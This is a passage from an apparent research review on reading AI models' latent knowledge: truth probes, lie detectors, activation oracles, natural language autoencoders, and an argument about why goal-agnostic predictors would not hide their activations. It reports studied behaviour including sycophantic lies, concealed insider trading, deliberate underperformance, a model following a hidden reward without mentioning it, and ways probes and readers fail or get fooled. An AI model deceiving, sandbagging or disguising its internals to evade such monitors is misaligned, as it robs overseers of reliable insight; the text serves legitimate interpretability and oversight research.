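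The proof shows that such probes exist, but training might never find them, and a linear formula might be unable to express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. CCS found the sentiment of the reviews when there was no extra word, but adding one lowered its accuracy on sentiment to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by which word had been added.

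They then replaced the random word with a character's opinion, either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", and the probes learned to predict Alice's opinion. In a third experiment, the task was to sort texts by topic, and the prompt described Alice's attitude only in general terms. Almost half of the CCS probes still learned her view on the texts where it mattered. Farquhar and colleagues expect that better methods will also have trouble distinguishing what a model knows from what a character it simulates would know. A pure predictor may represent many characters, so this difficulty would remain even if the predictor had no goals.

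Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on plain factual sentences and their negations and got accuracies of 50–57%. The probes had mostly learned to detect whether a sentence contained a negation.

Probes trained with labels also did poorly on negated statements. At the last layer of LLaMA 30B, a probe trained on the other topics classified 82.6% of scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", its accuracy fell to 40.8%, which is worse than guessing. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6%.

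They accept that more training data would probably fix negation. They worry more that people can only label statements whose truth they are sure of, and among those statements, "true" nearly coincides with "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by scientists". A probe that tracks any of these properties will pass the same tests. The translator and the simulator tie in the same way, and here the problem arises for a probe that is only a single formula.

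### What would count as a belief?

A probe that tracks the truth well may still not be reading what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man who forecasts share prices by predicting the opposite of what his uncle, who is always wrong, predicts. The nephew's forecasts are accurate and based entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are not the uncle's beliefs, since the uncle invests the other way. Similarly, training rewards a probe for accurate answers, whatever the model does with the information.

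They therefore borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about that property, if the model uses the pattern in its task, and if the pattern can be wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes four related conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Uniformity means that the same representation works across many subjects. It matters most to anyone building a reporter, because it would let them extend the reporter from questions they can check to questions they can't. Uniformity comes in degrees, and according to the paper, real models are probably only partly uniform.

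Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe finds by changing the activations and watching the output, as others did with Othello-GPT's board. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) found some directions in a model's activations (sets of weights like the probe's w) that track one kind of truth and others that track many kinds. Pushing the activations along the narrow directions made the model more confident in correct answers, but pushing them along the general one made it slightly worse. So the model may make little use of the general direction, even though that direction would suit a reader best because it covers the most subjects.

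In practice, most experimenters assume a model believes whatever it consistently says when it has no incentive to say otherwise. This standard is sensible for testing lie detectors, but it can't be applied to knowledge the model never puts into words.

### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues built models whose answers sometimes differ from the right answer in a known way. They fine-tuned eight language models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of twelve subjects to make 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly if the prompt contains the name "Alice" and makes a systematic mistake if it contains "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" calls a sum true only if its first digit is one too high, so it labels 34 + 25 = 69 true and 34 + 25 = 59 false.

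They trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's output are the same. A probe might learn to read either of them, and nothing in its training can tell which. On Bob's prompts the two differ, so testing the probe there shows which one it learned. Mallen and colleagues measured the result as a share of the gap between two reference scores:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

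The floor is the score of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on Alice's correct answers. The best method was logistic regression on pairs of texts like those in CCS, but with labels. It recovered 89% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

Their hardest test is closer to the SmartVault. They trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap. That share varied by subject, from 92% for whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere to only 40% for a set of science questions. CCS recovered 54%, but only 15% when it was trained on every prompt, even though its supposed advantage is that it can use unlabelled data.

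Probes on middle layers mostly kept to the correct answer, while some on later layers switched to whatever the model was about to output. When Mallen and colleagues mixed about ten phrasings of each question for one of the models, Mistral 7B, the average share across all methods fell from 63% to 41%, although the best method lost only four percentage points.

They also tried raising an alarm without recovering the answer. They recorded the pattern of probe scores across all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new pattern lay from the usual ones. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.94, without training on any examples of untruthful behaviour.

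The experiments show that a model can keep a readable representation of the right answer while it outputs a wrong one. But the conditions made probing easier. Bob's mistakes follow short rules, fine-tuning had trained each model to give the correct answers under Alice's name, and nothing in the training rewarded the model for making its activations harder to read.

### From one lie to another

A probe trained on one topic can appear to transfer easily to others. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe trained on Qwen2.5-1.5B's honest and false answers about geography, science or history, with twelve facts in each subject. Trained on any one subject, the probe scored an AUROC of 1.0 on the other two. But every lie followed the same template, and *Rift* warns that the probe may have learned the template.

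Ying and colleagues ran a larger test on Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote true and false statements about definitions, the real world, logical inferences and fictional worlds, and took a fifth set, about ethical behaviour, from existing data. A probe trained on any one set worked well on the others, but did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, they asked the model a science or mathematics question, asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer.

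When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the kinds of data together, it did well on all of them, including sycophancy. So a general direction exists, but the probes trained on narrower data had not found it. They could also explain when a probe would work on another kind of data. Comparing the weights of two probes, with more importance given to the directions in which the data vary most, accounted for 98% of the variation in how well one probe did on the other's data. But this comparison requires a probe trained on labelled examples of the new kind of lie, so it can't predict whether an existing probe will work on a kind that nobody has seen.

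Training a model as a chat assistant seems to make its sycophantic lies harder for probes to detect. Probes for other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on these lies in Llama 70B before chat training and 0.62 after it. The earlier version is much closer to a pure predictor, so the difference fits the view that predictors are easier to read, though 0.74 is still weak.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published a probe that several recent studies use as their baseline. It is meant to detect an intention to deceive rather than a false statement. Its training data pair each unfinished sentence, such as "The blue whale is the…", with two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. The probe must distinguish the two cases before the sentence is complete enough to be true or false. It originally scored above 0.96 on examples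 of concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested the recipe on Google's Gemma 2 9B with ten sets of deceptive and honest answers, and it averaged 0.689. They trained 2,000 variants and found that the wording of the two instructions explained 70.6% of the differences in performance, far more than the layer or the choice of facts. The best single wording raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best wording for each type of deception raised it to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results, so that figure is closer to an upper limit.

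By contrast, a probe trained on examples from the same source as the test set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Gemma's activations evidently contain the information a probe needs to separate these lies from honest answers. The hard part is finding that information without examples of the lie in question, and no such examples exist for latent knowledge.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked into what earlier probes were reading instead. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from the same models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the assistant normally says, even if it was sincere for the character. Of eight published probes, many failed to flag the characters' false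 claims, particularly when both the true and the false answer appeared under the character's instructions, so that the instructions no longer gave the label away.

To find out why, they built three tests in which truth goes against something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** The prompt shows a series of wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewards them, so a false answer becomes the more probable continuation.
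- **A character's belief.** The instructions say that the character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, without telling the model to say so.
- **Compliance.** The question is 7 + 6 and the answer has to be in square brackets. The true answer appears as "(13)" and the false one as "[11]", so only the false answer follows the instruction.

All eight probes failed at least one of these tests. von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new linear probe on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with instructions, and it passed all three. They designed it after seeing how the others failed, so a test on confusions they hadn't thought of would be more convincing. Still, the result suggests that the earlier probes failed more because of their training data than because they were linear.

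Some deception contains no false statement for a truth probe to find. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) showed that some open models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false.

### Larger models and stricter thresholds

Much of this evidence comes from old models. Llama 3.3 70B, which several of these studies used, ranks below a recent 2-billion-parameter reasoning model on the capability index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether better models are harder to read. They ran four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Two of the detectors were activation probes, the Apollo probe and a new one that reads the model's activation as it answers the follow-up question "did you lie?". The other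 two used the model's output probabilities and its written reasoning.

When a prompt told the models to lie about trivia they knew, all four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5. So greater capability alone doesn't seem to make this kind of lie harder to detect.

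Both probes did much worse on 13 models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies to 0.52, and the follow-up probe's fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75, so they often ranked lies above honest answers, but their thresholds were in the wrong place. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may help as one tool among several.

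A threshold error had inflated an earlier result. The 2025 paper on the Apollo probe reported that the probe caught 96% of lies in a role-playing test while flagging 1% of harmless answers. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set the threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of whole answers. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies.

Denials of knowledge may be the hardest lies for these probes to detect. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers that open models wrote. One part of the benchmark asks a model whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question, after other tests have indicated that it does. On this part, the benchmark's standard probe scored an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B, meaning it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than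 lies. A similar probe at the model's middle layer ranked the answers well, but it flagged none of the lies at the usual threshold.

Good rankings on this set can also be misleading, because nearly all the lies are some version of "I do not know". A rule that calls every such reply a lie scores 0.916 without using any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared lies and honest denials that used exactly the same words. For this comparison, they built a probe from 60 questions that the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places, each followed by the same scripted denial. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials on two of four models and narrowly on a third.

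That probe needed no examples of lying, which is encouraging for efforts to read knowledge that a model doesn't report. But it may have detected something besides knowledge, since a classifier given only the text could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time. Across the whole benchmark, Al Zami and colleagues tested six detectors with thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None caught even half of the lies on any of the four models.

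## How can a language model be trained to describe another model's activations?

A reader that answers in words could reveal things that nobody thought to build a probe for. But it has to be a language model, which has its own knowledge and is well able to guess. Its correct answers may come from the activations, from its general knowledge, or from a prompt that the user could have read directly.

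### Questions with known answers

Early methods inserted activations into an ordinary language model that had not been trained on such inputs, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes as an inherent weakness. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned a model to interpret activations. They gave the target model an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, followed by ordinary conversation, and had a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction. Then they inserted the target model's activations into a second copy of it and trained the copy to answer the questions. They did not give the copy the instruction, so it had to infer it from the activations.

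*Activation Oracles* keeps this set-up and widens the training. The oracle's prompt contains the number of a layer, a row of placeholders and a question, for example whether the sentiment is positive. At each placeholder, early in the oracle's own computation, the method adds one of the target model's activations:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder, v is the target model's activation, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from any layer have a size the oracle can handle.

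The oracles trained on about a million examples. Some were LatentQA's questions about instructions. Others were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true. The remaining 600,000 or so required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. Any text can supply examples of this last kind, because the text contains the answer. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter oracle and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

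The researchers then tested the oracles on models that had learned something absent from their prompts, though the oracles had not been trained on activations from such models. Twenty versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B each gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier technique for reading internals. On a version of Llama 3.3 70B that followed hidden instructions encoded as strings of letters and digits, the oracle succeeded 59% of the time and the best earlier technique 52%.

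A harder test used 100 invented people. The researchers taught several models each person's favourite food, sport and so on, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only the person's name. On the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained oracle to about 14% with the full training mixture. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it reached 35%. When asked directly about these people, the open models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions correctly but were close to chance on yes-or-no versions, so the facts may not have been firmly represented in the activations. The full mixture gave the best result in ten of twelve combinations of model and test, so wider training did seem to help.

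### Did the answer come from the activations?

The simplest check is to give the question and the original prompt to a model that receives no activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, using factual questions, such as which currency a country uses, from earlier evaluations of these readers. A LatentQA reader averaged 64% on Llama 3.1 8B and 61% on Ministral 8B. The same two models scored 64% and 68% from the text alone.

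They also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. Llama did about as well as the reader on most kinds of question. A reader could therefore pass these tests by recovering the prompt, which researchers call text inversion, and answering from general knowledge.

Li and colleagues devised the test with invented people to separate the target model's knowledge from the reader's. *Activation Oracles* later adapted it. In the first version, each person's attributes suited their name, and the LatentQA reader gave the right country of origin 72% of the time. After the researchers shuffled the attributes and retrained the target model, the reader's accuracy fell to 3%. When both names and attributes were pure fantasy, it got nothing right. Its answers about the shuffled people matched the original attributes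 better than the ones the target model had learned, so it was evidently relying on its own associations with the names.

The reverse experiment counts just as much against the method. When the reader had learned about the fantasy people and the target model hadn't, the reader still answered between 12% and 45% of questions correctly, depending on the attribute, even though the target model's activations could not have supplied those answers. The later oracles scored their 14% and 35% on shuffled attributes too, so broader training has improved the results, but most of their answers were still wrong.

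*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports further checks on the released oracles for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. One check holds the words fixed while the activations change. Qwen3 32B worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary measurement, and the researchers picked 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in both conditions. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions of 53 of them. It never identified what was missing. The oracle may have relied on the words, but the result would be the same if the activations at those phrases contained no information about the missing measurement. A probe on the same activations could help distinguish these explanations.

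Another check is to question the oracle without giving it any activations. Qwen3 has learned facts about politically sensitive events in China that it refuses to discuss or contradicts in its answers, and the oracle seemed able to extract them. But on some prompts, the oracle revealed more without activations. It is a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so it has the same knowledge, and the fine-tuning had apparently loosened the censorship.

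Some signal remained after these controls. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate, the oracle detected the change while the generated text was still nearly identical to the original. In another test, the oracle had to explain why Qwen was about to change course mid-calculation. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, but this fell to about 5% when the researchers excluded answers that a model could guess from the preceding text.

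In another test, nearly half of the oracle's answers were too vague to be useful. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) attributes some of this vagueness to the LatentQA data, whose questions are about details of a user's prompt instead of the model's reasoning. Training on text that the target model wrote, with questions that can't be answered from nearby words, brought modest but significant improvements.

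It would help to know when an oracle is guessing. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compares five ways of estimating this on the secret-word task. The best method was to list candidate words and have the oracle score each one. But the auditor must be able to list the possible answers beforehand, which loses much of the oracle's advantage over a probe.

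An oracle can also be confident and still miss a concept that is present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that fail to report particular concepts. According to an accompanying summary, the original oracle could still name the concept from the same activations, and a linear probe could find it inside the failing oracle. The oracle failed when turning that information into a word, and disabling some of its later layers restored the answer.

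### Turning an activation into text and back

When researchers ask an oracle a question, such as whether the target model thinks a user is Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question itself. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders avoid this problem because they take no questions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives the technical details.

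The method trains two copies of the target model. One, the verbalizer, writes descriptions of the activations, and the other, the reconstructor, recovers the activations from those descriptions. This is like translating a sentence into another language and back to see whether the meaning survives. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* uses this analogy to motivate a closely related method, which Slava Chalnev developed independently.

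Each step of training goes as follows:

1. The target model processes some text, and the researchers record one activation, h.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of h.
3. The reconstructor turns each description into an estimate, ĥ, and the researchers compute the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖².
4. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions with small errors, while ordinary supervised training moves the reconstructor's estimates closer to h.

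The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error from always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the two modules reduce it to 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The readers in the paper reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

Unmodified copies of the target model are a poor starting point because the verbalizer writes nonsense when it first receives an activation. So before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read text passages and describe what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained the verbalizer to produce these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the descriptions. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4 and readable text.

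### What the reconstruction score leaves out

The squared error doesn't depend on whether the description makes sense to a person. If the verbalizer wrote "teapot" for every activation about French history and the reconstructor learned the convention, both would still score well. In some early runs without the preparatory training, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. The preparatory training and a penalty for drifting too far from the initial style make this less likely, but rewarding accurate reconstruction still doesn't rule it out.

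A description can score well without being true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) distinguishes descriptions sufficient to recover an activation from descriptions faithful to what the activation does. Suppose a description identifies the topic correctly but adds a false claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. The false claim lowers the verbalizer's score only to the extent that the extra words shift the reconstruction.

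Some true information in a description earns no reward, because the reconstructor has to make a single guess. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the activations that fit the description. For example, if an activation were a single number, one description might leave −1 and 1 equally likely, while another might leave a three-quarters chance of 0 and a one-eighth chance each of −2 and 2. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with an expected squared error of 1, so both descriptions earn the same score even though they make quite different claims. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead models the full distribution of activations that fit a description. On three families of open models, this kept the gains in information while slowing the growth of false claims and bad writing.

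Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their descriptions became more informative with training. They tested readers of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on five tasks where they knew what the activations ought to contain. Scores improved on all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification task, for example, the Opus reader's score rose from 83% to 86%. That reader had the lowest FVE of the three but the best results on four of the five tasks. Differences between the target models make the comparison hard to interpret, but users can't judge from FVE alone which reader will be more useful.

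A language model that read only the prompts would probably do well on all five tasks, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. The results therefore show that training improves the readers, but not that the readers convey anything the text doesn't.

A substantial share of the claims about the text were false, and that share stayed roughly flat through training. General themes were more reliable than specifics. For instance, when given a passage about Korean historical records, the Opus reader named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true, and deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. However, neither test reliably showed whether a single claim was true.

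People can read the text to check claims about it, but this doesn't work for claims about what the model was thinking. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not label even implausible descriptions false, because they might reflect something odd in the model's computation.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reduced false claims by having another model grade the descriptions during a short final phase of training. Grading throughout training made the descriptions vague. More importantly for latent knowledge, the grader ignored claims about the target model's inner state because it couldn't verify them. It could reward accuracy only on claims that could already be checked, just as the SmartVault's owners can label only the easy scenes.

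Verbalizers may invent details partly because the activation doesn't contain the real ones. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims by a released reader of Qwen2.5 7B with a false alternative. The original descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction, but only about 2% of the replacements made the score noticeably worse. This understates how many claims mattered, since a control using a similar approach detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. But probes that Dingeto trained on the same activations also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general subject. A verbalizer that keeps writing specific claims from such activations will have to make many of them up.

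Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for a private code between the two modules by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French. The FVE fell only a little, and the drop didn't grow over training. This is good evidence against codes based on word choice or layout. But a paraphrase preserves the meaning, including any false claims, so the test would miss a code that used false claims as signals.

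Dingeto found this in a small artificial setting built from story templates, where the true contents of each activation were known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to depend on false claims. One code used a detail that the target model hadn't yet encountered when the activation was recorded. To expose the codes, Dingeto swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained alongside the verbalizer. The share of coded claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their influence.

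The codes disappeared when Dingeto trained the target model to keep chosen facts easy to read with a linear formula. This training requires someone to choose the facts and supply the right answers, so it doesn't directly help with facts that nobody can label. The experiment shows that the objective allows such codes and that paraphrasing may not find them, but it doesn't show that the much larger Claude readers use them.

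Training a reader for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on sixteen H100 GPUs, not counting the preparatory stage. The reader writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading every position is impractical in texts longer than about ten thousand tokens. By comparison, a linear probe computes only one weighted sum per position.

Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over many positions and describing the average. This worked well for detecting that a model had fabricated a result, because the signal was present throughout the fabricated passage. It worked badly for detecting secret words, because their signal appeared mainly at the start of the model's reply and averaging diluted it. A user would therefore need some idea of what they were looking for to choose how many positions to average.

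### Editing the description

Researchers can go beyond comparing a description with the text and test it causally. They change what the description claims, make the corresponding change to the activation, and see whether the target model behaves accordingly. The reconstructor makes this easy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description in which Opus 4.6 appeared to be planning a rhyme with "rabbit" and replaced the rabbit words with mouse equivalents. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the scaled difference to Opus's activation at the end of the first line. About half the time, Opus then rhymed with "mouse" or "house".

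That could have happened just because the edit pushed Opus towards the word "mouse", even if Opus hadn't planned anything. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. A user asked Opus for an odd number, but the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, included a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference at a single token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than after a random change of the same kind.

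The edit concerned the reward, not the type of number to produce, so the result supports the claim that Opus represented even numbers as rewarded and acted on that. But the original behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Success with one edited claim also doesn't validate the rest of the description, which may include details that don't affect the behaviour.

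### Beyond what the text reveals

Bazzani and Mossing provide the best evidence that these readers can reveal information a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3 8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essayist's native language. They gave Qwen either the document or descriptions of its own activations from a few places in the document. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

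Qwen seems to have picked up clues that help it predict the next word but that it couldn't use when asked directly. Some of the improvement may instead come from the verbalizer's preparatory training, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the example descriptions. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the information was within reach of a stronger model. This makes the test possible to score, but it also means that the experiment only covers knowledge that a weaker model can't state and an available judge can check.

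More training didn't reliably make the verbalizer's descriptions more informative. All the evaluations improved in the first 100 steps, but accuracy at identifying a book's period then declined while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbalizer may have replaced useful observations with details that helped reconstruction more. One way to help reconstruction is to repeat the input. A version that received activations from twelve consecutive positions copied an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the text, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

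Readers have been less successful at explaining why a model did something. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected unexpected behaviour from ordinary prompts and tested possible causes by editing the prompts. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, claimed that a short program that picks a random number returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The program's two parameters were named "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the mistake from 26 of 30 responses to one.

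They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether each edit would change the behaviour. Opus always had the transcript, and in some conditions it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a tool that breaks activations down into labelled features. None of the three improved its predictions. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, AUROC changed by between −0.012 and +0.004 across different limits on tool use, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Other predictor models gave the same result.

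This test is hard because the transcript already contains a lot of evidence, and some effects may be impossible to predict without making the edit. But the tools' output also lacked statements that would have helped. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference.

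Even when a reader suggests the right cause, the reader may not have been necessary to find it. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined four behaviours that Anthropic had used to illustrate its autoencoders, some of them from its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour and asked for possible causes. The first three guesses included the reader's explanation in at least 60% of attempts.

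Karvonen and colleagues think the tools do better on models with an implanted secret because the secret shows up as a concept that isn't in the prompt. Looking for something out of place is often enough to find it. In the random-number example, nothing was out of place because "max" and "min" were already in the prompt, and a description that mentions them doesn't identify them as the reason for the mistake.

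## Why would a goal-agnostic model leave its internals readable?

Readers made many mistakes in these experiments, even though nobody had trained a target model to resist them. A model that disguised its activations would be even harder to read, but porby argues that goal-agnostic models would have no reason to disguise their activations.

### What counts as goal-agnostic

porby's *FAQ* defines a goal-agnostic system by two conditions:

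- Nobody could accurately describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the state of the outside world.
- A random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerously capable optimiser that pursues goals in the world and resists correction.

An unconditional preference applies whatever the input. Humans have many. A parent, for example, wants a child to be safe no matter what question somebody has just asked. A goal-agnostic system's preferences, if they can be called that, are only about which output to give for which input. porby explains this with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An agent can then be described as choosing whatever has the highest expected number. The function that best fits a goal-agnostic system would reward only the right match between input and output. The system controls its output completely, so it doesn't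 need to change anything else to do well.

One could describe any agent this way, even a person, by listing what it would do for every possible input. A system is therefore goal-agnostic only if the simpler description, that it has fixed preferences about the world, doesn't fit it.

porby illustrates the need for the other condition with a machine that has a switch. With the switch to the left, the machine does nothing. With the switch to the right, it tries to bring about the worst outcomes it can. The machine as a whole has no unconditional preferences, since everything depends on the switch, but a blind flip is a disaster half the time. In a language model, the prompt acts as the switch. porby imagines it having something like 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which produces the devil. The number is only an illustration, and it concerns accidents. Somebody who looks for the bad position on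 purpose may well find it, and porby regards such misuse as an extreme danger.

### From no goals to no hiding

Suppose a predictor's activations carry the information that the diamond has left the vault. The network could store this in a form that a probe reads easily or in one that no known probe can read. A model that wanted the diamond stolen would benefit from the second form, because people who read the activations could stop the theft. So would a model that wanted money or wanted to avoid retraining, if it understood that people were inspecting it. Hiding information is useful for almost any goal about the world, but only as a means to that goal. A goal-agnostic model has no such goal, so it has no motive to hide anything.

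porby attaches a condition: training must never act directly on the model's internal representation. If developers reward a model whenever a truth probe gives its activations a high score, the training itself will shape the activations to suit the probe, whether or not the model has any goals. A footnote in the *FAQ* asks developers not to do this.

According to porby, the argument still holds when a user asks the model to play a deceptive role. As long as nobody uses the results to update the weights, the machinery behind the role stays as transparent as that of a model that predicts chess moves. This is a fairly modest claim, because even a model that predicts moves in a simpler game can be hard to read. Researchers at first looked for Othello-GPT's board in the wrong terms.

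### Models and their characters

A predictor trained on human writing can continue a story, an argument or a chess game, and in doing so reproduces the behaviour of agents. Some researchers call such a model a simulator, and the agents are the characters it simulates. porby compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a murderer's body does but do not have murder as a goal.

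A model that predicts well will continue a chess game between strong players with strong moves, and a game between beginners with blunders. The character making the moves in each game has a preference about the board, which for the strong player is to win, but no single preference about the board describes the model in both games. porby claims goal agnosticism only for the model and expects trouble if developers put strong optimisation pressure on a character without great care.

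To write convincing lines for a deceptive character, the predictor has to keep track of what the character knows and what the character wants others to believe. The character may have good reason to keep a plan secret, but it doesn't control how the network stores that plan. Reading the activations might therefore reveal the plan even though the text conceals it.

The reader would still have to work out whose plan or belief it had found. When Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to their prompts, probes learned to predict the character's view instead of the answer. Porby also acknowledges that finding a plan does little good if people let a very capable deceptive character act freely.

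### Why prediction might produce such models

porby's main example is a network that learns to predict two players, one of ordinary chess and one of antichess, in which the aim is to lose. If the antichess player's preferences leak into an ordinary game, the network predicts bad moves and training weakens the leak. In an antichess game, the same preferences improve the prediction and training strengthens them. The network ends up with preferences that depend on which game it is looking at.

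The network could also be trained to predict players of Go and every other game, at every level of skill, and then human writing, computer programs and logs of physical measurements. Each addition shrinks the set of preferences common to everything the network predicts, and a temperature log has no preferences at all. The argument depends on this breadth. porby doesn't think a perfect predictor of one particular person would be goal-agnostic, since it would behave as that person does. A predictor of all humans might keep whatever goals every human shares, which porby finds acceptable.

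Training might instead produce a model whose goal is to predict well, not just one that is good at prediction. Such a model could steer a text towards words that make the rest easier to predict. In ordinary training, however, the next word always comes from the training text, whatever the model predicted, so favouring such words makes the current prediction worse without making later ones easier. Reinforcement learning could produce this goal if the model wrote a long passage itself and was rewarded for the total number of correct predictions in it, because steering would then increase the reward.

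porby's broader point is that predicting every word leaves a network much less freedom than a distant reward does. If a simulated walker earns 100 points for getting past a line and nothing otherwise, it may learn to exploit a software bug that launches it sideways at Mach 7. A reward that also scores each movement for its resemblance to human walking rules out most such solutions. Likewise, next-word prediction checks the network at every step, so an unwanted goal has many chances to show up as an error.

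### What a biased prediction costs

The size of that error is easy to calculate. Language models usually train on log loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. Suppose that the next word is "safe" half the time and "gone" the other half. A model that says 0.5 has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. If a goal leads it to give "safe" a probability of q instead, its average loss rises by

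extra loss = −½ ln(4q(1 − q))

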